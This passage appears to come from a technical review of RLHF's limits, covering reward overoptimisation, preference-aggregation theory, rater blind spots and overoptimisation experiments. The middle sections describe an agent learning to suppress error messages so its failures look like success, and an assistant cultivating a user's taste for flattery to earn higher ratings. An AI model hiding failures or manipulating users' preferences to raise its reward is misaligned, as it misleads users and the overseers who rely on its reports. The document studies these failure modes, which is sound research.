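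All these tests measured the proxy's total score, because nobody can observe its error separately. Laidlaw and colleagues face the same difficulty in measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward. They confirmed a positive correlation for their language model, but the "true" reward in that test was another reward model, which they found could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

In practice, the reward's errors are probably not independent of quality. If they were independent and light-tailed, harder optimisation should keep improving quality, but Gao and colleagues found that it eventually made quality worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models they tested did not.

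## Theory: what comparisons leave out, however many are collected

Suppose the errors discussed so far were gone, so that raters supplied unlimited comparisons and the reward model predicted every choice as well as possible. Training would then optimize for what the comparisons show, but they might not show how strongly people feel, what people failed to notice, or whether their wishes will stay the same.

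### Many people, one score

Suppose 60 percent of people mildly prefer response A to response B, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other 40 percent strongly prefer B, with a utility of 10 for B and 0 for A. If everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60 percent of comparisons, and a perfect reward model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Yet A's mean utility is 0.6 and B's is 4.

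Strong optimisation again magnifies the majority's lead. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 raises A's probability to 98 percent and lowers mean utility from 2.3 to 0.66.

A better algorithm cannot fix this. Suppose instead that A is worth 10 to the majority and B is worth 1 to the minority. The mean utilities become 6 for A and 0.4 for B, but every comparison comes out as before. An algorithm that receives only comparisons must rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved more generally that even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, no deterministic algorithm always recovers the ranking by mean utility.

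They attribute the problem to *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or instructions. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off. Most customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms students who need the money.

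Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed what the reward model learns in place of mean utility. It ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof is short. When the reward model fits best, no small change to a score can reduce the loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this means that for every response y,

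average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

This ranking agrees with mean utility if hidden context acts like random noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The grant example doesn't meet that condition, because income affects the value of one topic far more than others. Borda also tends to give extreme utilities less weight than an average would. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

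A Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so Borda puts red first although three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

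Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green could stand for a slightly worse paraphrase of red. Language models produce many such paraphrases, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and how many end up in a dataset is partly an accident of sampling. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide when two responses count as close.

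Borda also gives raters a reason to lie. If blue's three supporters claimed to rank red last, blue would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one case of hidden context on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7 percent of the time on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1 percent of the time. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the bottom of that range. This reduced the rate to 13.4 percent and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The method finds responses on which the labels conflict and scores them cautiously, but it can't recover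 how strongly raters hold their preferences.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give every response its own score. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which is how it can score responses that nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models of this kind whose rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that fitting such rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can violate two requirements from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A scores higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking that the model can express, the model produces that ranking.

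Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this can happen even with a single rater. Suppose the rater gives the second of two features ten times as much weight as the first. Response a has one unit of the first feature, b has neither feature, and c has 0.01 units of the second and −0.01 of the first. The rater values a at 0.1, c at 0.009 and b at 0. A reward model fitted with weights of a fixed overall size puts almost all of that weight on the first feature, where the large differences are. It correctly ranks a first, but it ranks b above c. When raters disagree, the weights need no explicit limit, because large weights make the loss on disputed pairs very large.

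Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimity, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. These theorems construct bad cases but don't estimate how common they are. Halpern and colleagues add that developers often train the features along with the weights, and that perfect unanimity among many raters is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat written principles as the voters. Unanimity is common when there are only a few principles, and a violation means that a response can score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

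They also found that if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, fitting a weighted sum respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still go against a consistent majority. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, enforce both requirements by adding a separate correction to each response's score. The corrections can't extend to new responses, so only the weighted sum is usable in practice. On a dataset of real disagreements, their weighted sum broke the requirements 16 percent less often than the standard one.

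*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks why RLHF works so well if it violates such basic axioms. Part of the answer, according to the summary in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), is that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison, so the data contain no split votes. But that rater's choice may differ from what most people would have chosen. Many developers instead collect several labels and keep only the majority's choice, which makes the reward model rank responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the colour example, this puts blue first. In the example with 60 and 40 percent, it still puts A first, because majority rule ignores intensity too.

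Majorities can also contradict one another. If three people rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single set of scores can match all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that, for general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of raters grows. Real raters share many tastes, so their majorities may cycle less often.

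### How much average utility is at stake

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss from ignoring intensity. They scale everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume people choose with some randomness. Someone whose utilities for two responses differ by d picks the one they prefer with probability σ(ηd), where a larger η means more consistent choices.

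This randomness is useful because people who barely care choose against their own preference more often than people who care a lot. In a rescaled version of the first example, A is worth 0.1 to the majority and B is worth 1 to the minority. At η = 10, the majority pick A only 73 percent of the time, while the minority almost always pick B. B therefore wins 56 percent of all comparisons, and the reward model ranks the two correctly. At η = 20, raters are more consistent and the majority pick A 88 percent of the time, so A wins 53 percent of all comparisons and the reward model wrongly ranks A above B.

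A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. In the example at η = 20, a policy that always gives A falls short of the best average utility by a factor of 0.4/0.06, or about 6.7. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person supplies one comparison, every method has distortion of at least about η/2. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at least about η and at most of order η².

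An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the η/2 minimum without a reward model. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer to any rival policy's at least half the time. Where majorities form a cycle, it mixes the responses in the cycle. With only two responses it follows the majority, so it too would choose A at η = 20. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size, even though this means sometimes departing from majority rankings.

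Gölz and colleagues' worst result for RLHF was that, under a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with η. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the original team) traces this to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. If the two distributions match and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is a substantial defence of RLHF, though even the best possible distortion grows with η. Keeping the distributions matched can also conflict with the usual remedy for policy drift, which is to collect labels on the latest policy's outputs rather than the reference policy's. Oko and colleagues found that the loss is moderate when the distributions differ moderately.

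Asking raters better questions may help more than finding better ways to combine their answers. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one reveals the full mix of preferences in a population. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

But even if we knew everyone's utilities, we would still have to decide how to combine them fairly, and comparisons can't determine that. One response might be worth 2 to everyone, and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Their average utility is the same, but a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them ranks the first response higher because everyone benefits equally from it. Liu and colleagues call the choice of target the central statistical challenge when raters differ, and list average,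 subgroup and personal utility among the candidates.

### What the rater cannot see

Now suppose there is only one rater, with fixed preferences. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when this rater sees only part of what the system did and fills in the rest from their own beliefs. RLHF then maximises how good the behaviour looks to the rater. This apparent value differs from the true value by the rater's mistakes:

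apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Lang and colleagues compare the resulting policy with an optimal one. The policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the optimal policy and the rater overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates it less than the optimal policy but its true value is lower. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

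Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees, with no randomness. If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

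One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. With numbers chosen only for illustration, the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a visible failure −2, and doing nothing 0. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. After a hidden failure the log is empty, and the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it never tried, so the empty log looks worth −0.6.

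| Agent's choice | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 4 | 4 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 4.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. As with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, more comparisons would only reinforce the mistake. The agent would have no incentive to hide errors if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above one third. Lang and colleagues ran their own version of this example and found that the trained agent stopped hiding errors exactly where their theory predicted.

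A more suspicious rater doesn't always train a better agent. In the second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the rater dislikes reading. If the rater assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the log anyway.

Lang and colleagues tested whether the training algorithm could correct for the rater's beliefs. They used simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly, and the correction produced the best policy in three of four tests where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that gives an enormous value to succeeding with errors suppressed would fit every comparison perfectly. In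 the second example, by contrast, the comparisons fully determine the values.

The theory assumes that raters don't learn what the policy tends to do. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the agent hid failures would judge it correctly on average. Real raters are unlikely to know this about a policy that is still changing. Later experiments tested whether training misleads them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback only after showing the rater a simulated outcome, so that a good first impression counts for less. This helps when people predict outcomes badly, but not when the system has changed what they want.

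### Preferences that training can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The reward for an action then depends on the preferences a person holds when they judge it.

Suppose an assistant talks to a user ten times. If it answers honestly, the user rates each conversation 6. It could instead use the first conversation to encourage a taste for flattery, which earns a 4, and then flatter the user in the other nine, which earns a 9 each time. The user's ratings then total 85 for flattery, compared with 60 for honesty. By the user's original tastes, each of the nine flattering conversations would have earned only a 2, for a total of 22. Training a system on ratings as they arrive can therefore reward it for changing the user's tastes, even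 if nobody asked it to.

Training for one conversation at a time removes the incentive to flatter in this case, because flattery is rated lower at first. Carroll and colleagues found that shortening the horizon this way helps only partly. A system can also influence people within a single conversation, and some worthwhile help takes time to show results.

Judging by the user's original tastes would prevent the manipulation, but it would also penalise a teacher who helps someone enjoy difficult music. Judging by the final tastes would reward any system that can make people easy to please. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment when preferences change. Each either permitted influence that people may not want or was so cautious that it ruled out useful help. More ratings from any one version of the person don't settle which version should have authority.

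The risk depends on how developers collect feedback. A policy has little chance to shape later judgements when hired raters judge isolated responses. The incentive to do so is stronger when the ratings come from users over a long period, as in some deployed chatbots.

### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to preferences as a target, arguing that they are a poor stand-in for values. Two people may choose the same response, one because it is kind and the other because it is brief, and the label doesn't record the difference. They also argue that some values can't be placed on a common scale. Someone may think that neither a frank eulogy nor a gentle one is better, and still think so after a small mistake in the frank one is corrected. Equal scores can't represent this, because the correction would raise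 the frank eulogy's score and break the tie. A theory of how to satisfy preferences also doesn't determine which ones deserve to be satisfied.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. A good doctor, for example, doesn't simply do whatever the patient would rate most highly. The paper also proposes that everyone affected negotiate these standards.

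The best reply is that preferences can be evidence about a goal without being the goal. The mathematics of RLHF doesn't require raters to report what they like, so a developer can give them a written standard and ask which response meets it better. The reward model then learns their judgements about the standard. Developers already do something like this when they write detailed instructions for raters or have an AI compare responses against a list of principles.

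The reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up the idea that raters' tastes have any authority of their own. Raters will still interpret the same standard differently and miss hidden failures, and someone must still decide what happens when two principles conflict. Halpern and colleagues observe that a written list of principles is itself made by aggregating people's views.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, proposes asking raters what is wrong with a response instead. Cheng argues that preferences depend on context in endless ways, while errors are separate, checkable and finite in number, so a growing list of prohibitions should converge on acceptable behaviour. This is plausible for false statements and broken formats, but less convincing for agents like the energy-grid maintainer in Marklund and colleagues' example, whose designers can't list every dangerous fault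 in advance. Cheng offers no new experiments and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences.

### Which limits are fundamental

Casper, Davies and colleagues surveyed such problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They called a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if solving it would require something besides RLHF. The problems they called fundamental include that people can't judge difficult tasks well and can be misled, that one reward function can't represent a diverse society, that even one person's values are hard to express as a reward, and that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking.

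The claim about a diverse society has the clearest support from later theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons can't always identify even the average of people's utilities, let alone how utilities differ from person to person. This counts less against RLHF in particular because Oko and colleagues showed that, under the conditions they state, other methods using the same comparisons can do at most a constant factor better.

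Lang and colleagues' theorem supports the claim that people can be misled, and shows that a policy can mislead them without intending to. It also suggests that Casper and colleagues were too optimistic in listing partial observability as tractable. The problem is tractable if developers can show raters more. But where the rater can't see the relevant difference, even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs may leave the correct reward undetermined.

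Almost any imperfect proxy reward can be hacked in principle, but the results on light-tailed errors and correlated proxies describe conditions under which optimising the proxy still improves true quality.

Casper and colleagues also described a fundamental problem with the policy, which can behave badly in deployment even if every reward during training was correct. Theories of preference aggregation don't address this problem, because it concerns what the policy learns from its rewards.

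## Experiments with a simulated judge

Theory can bound the damage that an imperfect reward does, but researchers have to measure when real reward models start doing damage. This requires knowing the true quality of a policy's responses at many stages of optimisation and for many reward models, and human evaluation is too expensive for that. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $242 for each evaluation of a model on 805 instructions. A single curve of quality against optimisation takes dozens of such evaluations, and each point needs many labels because neighbouring points differ only slightly.

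Most researchers replace human judges with a large reward model and define its score, the *gold reward*, as true quality. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model learns from the labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and score the results with the gold model. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier work on overoptimisation relied on synthetic settings. That paper's own "non-synthetic" experiment also used GPT-4o in place of human judges.

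Such a simulation leaves out the step from the intended objective to the label. Whatever the gold model scores highly counts as good, so by definition it has no human blind spots and can't be persuaded of a falsehood. If the gold model had shared the evaluators' bad camera angle, the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would have counted as a success. Gao and colleagues, who cite that robot, call this omission the main limitation of their work. A falling gold reward is good evidence that a proxy has failed, but a rising one is weaker evidence of success because it can't reveal errors that the gold model shares.

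### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues established the design for these studies in 2022. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against these proxies using either best-of-n or PPO, with no KL penalty except in one experiment. They set the reference policy's average score to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

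As optimisation went on, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, even though the proxy reward was still rising. Two simple formulas fit the gold curves well. With d = √KL,

best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the proxy. The square root makes sense because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, and the theoretical ceiling σ√(2K) is also proportional to d.

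For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain is d − 0.2d². It is highest at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where d² is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples by the usual best-of-n formula. The gain returns to zero at d = a/b = 5, where d² is 25 nats.

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | Gold gain, in σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

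The curve is nearly flat around its peak. The best of 100 samples achieves 94 percent of the peak gain, and the best of 60,000 still achieves 93 percent. Drawing 200 billion samples is impractical, so the compute required limits how far best-of-n can go. Reinforcement learning lacks this limit because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run can pass its peak if nobody stops it.

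Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula as cleanly, and it can't be right for very small movements because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. The alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse.

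The two formulas imply different margins for error. Whatever the values of a and b, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks under best-of-n, and at e² (about 7.4) times under reinforcement learning.

### What moves the peak

**Larger reward models** raised the peak gain and moved it to a higher KL divergence. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold the coefficient *a* constant and let only *b* shrink. In the example above, halving *b* to 0.1 doubles the peak gain to 2.5 and moves the peak from 6.25 nats to 25, where the gain had previously fallen back to zero.

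More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Larger proxies did not cross the threshold noticeably earlier, though Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI, so it may be peculiar to their setup. Four passes over the same data did no better than one, but one pass over four times as much data did much better.

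Gao and colleagues did not see the larger policy exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. They tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

The result for the KL penalty was more surprising. At a given KL divergence, the penalty increased the policy's proxy reward but not its gold reward. In effect, it worked like stopping the run early. This is compatible with the large benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues measured, since their unpenalised policies may have been optimised too far. But a developer who knew when to stop would have had little use for the penalty in this setup. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings, and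 PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy.

They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward but still add to the divergence. A safe number of nats for one method therefore can't be used to set a limit for the other. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

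### Training without a separate reward model

DPO trains no separate reward model, so there is no outside score for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality still rises and then falls. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which fit the same kind of comparisons with different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

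As policies were allowed to move further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. When β allowed the most movement, the policies were often best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept its policies closer to the reference, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimisation.

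Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' test of two policies. In DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model too, which makes the two results conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. These results therefore support the rise and fall but don't establish which formula describes it.

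This is because comparisons barely constrain the probabilities DPO gives to responses nobody compared. In the earlier example, with a 73 percent preference for A over B and β = 0.2, DPO's loss is lowest when A is 148 times as probable as B, for example at 99.3 and 0.7 percent. If there is a third response C that no rater has seen, a policy that gives C 90 percent, A 9.93 percent and B 0.07 percent has the same loss, although it usually gives the untested response.

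Rafailov and colleagues proved a general version of this and observed it in a toy problem, a small tree of possible paths with a single recorded preference. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths that were not in the data. An ordinary reward model would at least have given those paths a score, though perhaps a bad one.

In this experiment, people supplied the training labels but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could come from disagreement between them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, avoided this problem by training an 11-billion-parameter gold model and using it both to relabel four public datasets and to judge the policies. They compared an offline version of IPO, which learns from the fixed dataset, with an online version, which learns from a proxy's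 judgements of the policy's latest responses. The policies and proxies each had 770 million parameters.

The performance of both versions rose and then fell on all four datasets. The online version reached a higher peak on each and generally did better at the same KL divergence, even though its proxy had learned from the same comparisons. Tang and colleagues also saved everything the online run had generated, shuffled it and used it for offline training. The results hardly improved on three of the four datasets, so broader data could not explain the gap. The order mattered because the online policy was always learning about responses it was currently likely to give.

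The online method also had a problem with drift. Tang and colleagues tracked the proxy's agreement with the gold model during the run and found that it fell as the policy's responses became less like those in the original data. Gao and colleagues had inferred this failure from their curves.

### How much more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but found no clean formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied one. Their limit on the gain from a KL divergence of K, σ√(2K), is half of a more general ceiling:

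gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The responses come from a large hypothetical pool, and each has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Whoever picks the pairs to compare knows neither the rewards nor which prompt will come up. When p is larger, comparisons made for one prompt are more often useful for another.

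The proof of the new half is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others. Any other response therefore still has expected reward μ, and choosing it gains nothing on average. Let Z be the amount by which the best suitable response among those compared exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The policy's gain can't be larger than the average of Z.

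For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the suitable responses that appear in the comparisons, where R is a response's reward. There are at most 2pM such responses on average, and with normal rewards each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). So

average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)

The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

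gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the inequality behind the KL limit, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Minimizing the right-hand side over t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), which completes the proof.

The ceiling applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO, and noisy labels can't raise it. Aouad and colleagues also showed that one method nearly reaches it. The method picks about √(2M) responses, compares every pair among them, and always gives the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. For large M and K, a version that respects the KL limit comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

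The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If p = 0.01 and there is no limit on how far the policy can move, 300,000 comparisons give a log(1 + 2pM) of 8.7 and a ceiling of 4.17σ. With 3 million comparisons, the logarithm is 11.0 and the ceiling is 4.69σ, so ten times as many labels raise the ceiling by about 12 percent.

The formula also suggests how far to optimise. With 300,000 comparisons in this example, increasing the KL divergence beyond 8.7 nats can't raise the ceiling, and each tenfold increase in data raises that limit by about 2.3 nats. But p is a stylised quantity that a developer can't determine from a dataset. The theory also predicts a plateau rather than a fall. A policy that used the comparisons perfectly would never get worse when allowed to move further, so the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves must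 come from proxies that use them imperfectly.

To test the predicted growth with M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they then measured the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

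With the smallest proxy and exact labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) fit peak gold reward with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. Across all proxy sizes, label types and optimisation methods, R² for the predicted form ranged from about 0.95 to 0.99. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, at least in this setup. It is much weaker evidence for the square root, because a curve linear in log M fit almost as well on the smallest proxy (R² = 0.990). With larger proxies and exact labels, though, the square root improved the fit by a statistically significant margin.

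The pattern also held with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues redrew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model based on the gold scores, and 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels changed. R² fell only slightly, to between 0.95 and 0.96, although plain log M now fit a little better than the predicted form for the smallest proxy. The result also does not seem to depend on the theory's assumption of normal rewards, because the gold scores were skewed towards low values in all four prompts they examined closely.

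The design can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from a greater variety of prompts.

The experiments left human preferences and policy training to future work. The second optimisation method, meant to imitate KL-regularised reinforcement learning, only reweighted responses that the reference policy had already written. A trained policy can produce responses that would practically never appear among 8,192 samples, and the theory of heavy-tailed errors gives reason to worry about those responses in particular.

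### Judges that miss the problem

A simulated judge can agree well with people and still misrepresent overoptimisation. Dubois and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated judge. One was GPT-4 with a single prompt, which agreed with the majority of three human raters about as often as another human rater did. The other was a pool of 13 judges, built from several language models and prompts, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random.

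When the single GPT-4 judge both supplied the labels and evaluated the results, there was no overoptimisation, and the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO. With the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell, as they did with human raters. Dubois and colleagues suspect that people's inconsistency makes reward models worse, which makes win rates start falling sooner. The single GPT-4 judge was far more consistent than the crowdworkers. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' labels were perfectly consistent and their gold rewards still fell.

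The gold model can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues printed a set of best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower, at −0.34. The experiment was designed to catch this kind of error. But the best of 30,000 was a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55, so it counts as a better answer than the sponge in the simulation.

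In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale. They studied creative writing, using language models that compare pairs of stories as proxies. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story in each pair labeled as better. It matched the vote on 79 percent of held-out pairs. The proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion and were trained with an online form of DPO.

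Larger proxies generally trained better policies, as scored by the gold model, even when the proxy was already larger than the policy, but more accurate proxies often did not. Proxies that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often at every size than those that answered immediately, yet in seven of eight matched settings they trained policies with a lower peak gold-model score. One reasoning proxy also trained a better policy at 79.2 percent accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3 percent. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories was a poor predictor of how reliable a proxy would remain once a policy was being optimised against it.

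Raychev and colleagues then examined the policies' stories. In one setting, the gold model rated the policy highly even though 94 percent of its stories began with the same line. The gold model compares two stories written for the same prompt, so it cannot detect repetition across prompts. A person reading a batch of the stories would quickly notice it.

They also tested whether the advantage of the proxies that answered immediately held under a different judge. The gold model also answers immediately and belongs to the same model family as the proxies, so it might favor the same stories. A larger model from that family compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the story from the policy trained by immediate-answer proxies in 42 pairs, which is hardly different from chance.

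## Experiments judged by people

Human judges have to turn what they want into a choice, a step that simulated judges leave out. They can recognize a gibberish summary even when a reward model scores it highly. But they also miss errors, and a win rate based on their choices counts an answer as a success even if they chose it because they missed its errors. Researchers need tasks with known correct answers to measure how often this happens. The first large experiments on language models mostly lacked such tasks, but they are still good evidence that RLHF produces outputs people prefer.

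### Summaries that beat the originals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They changed how they collected labels after Ziegler and colleagues had trouble with label quality. They sent raters large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches. They also wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and gave raters regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

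The team also checked whether the raters' standards were changing. Most batches included some comparisons between summaries by people and summaries by a model without preference training. If raters had begun to favour one kind more often than before, their criteria had probably shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This test takes little effort and can detect one sort of change in standards, although it can't detect a blind spot that raters had from the start.

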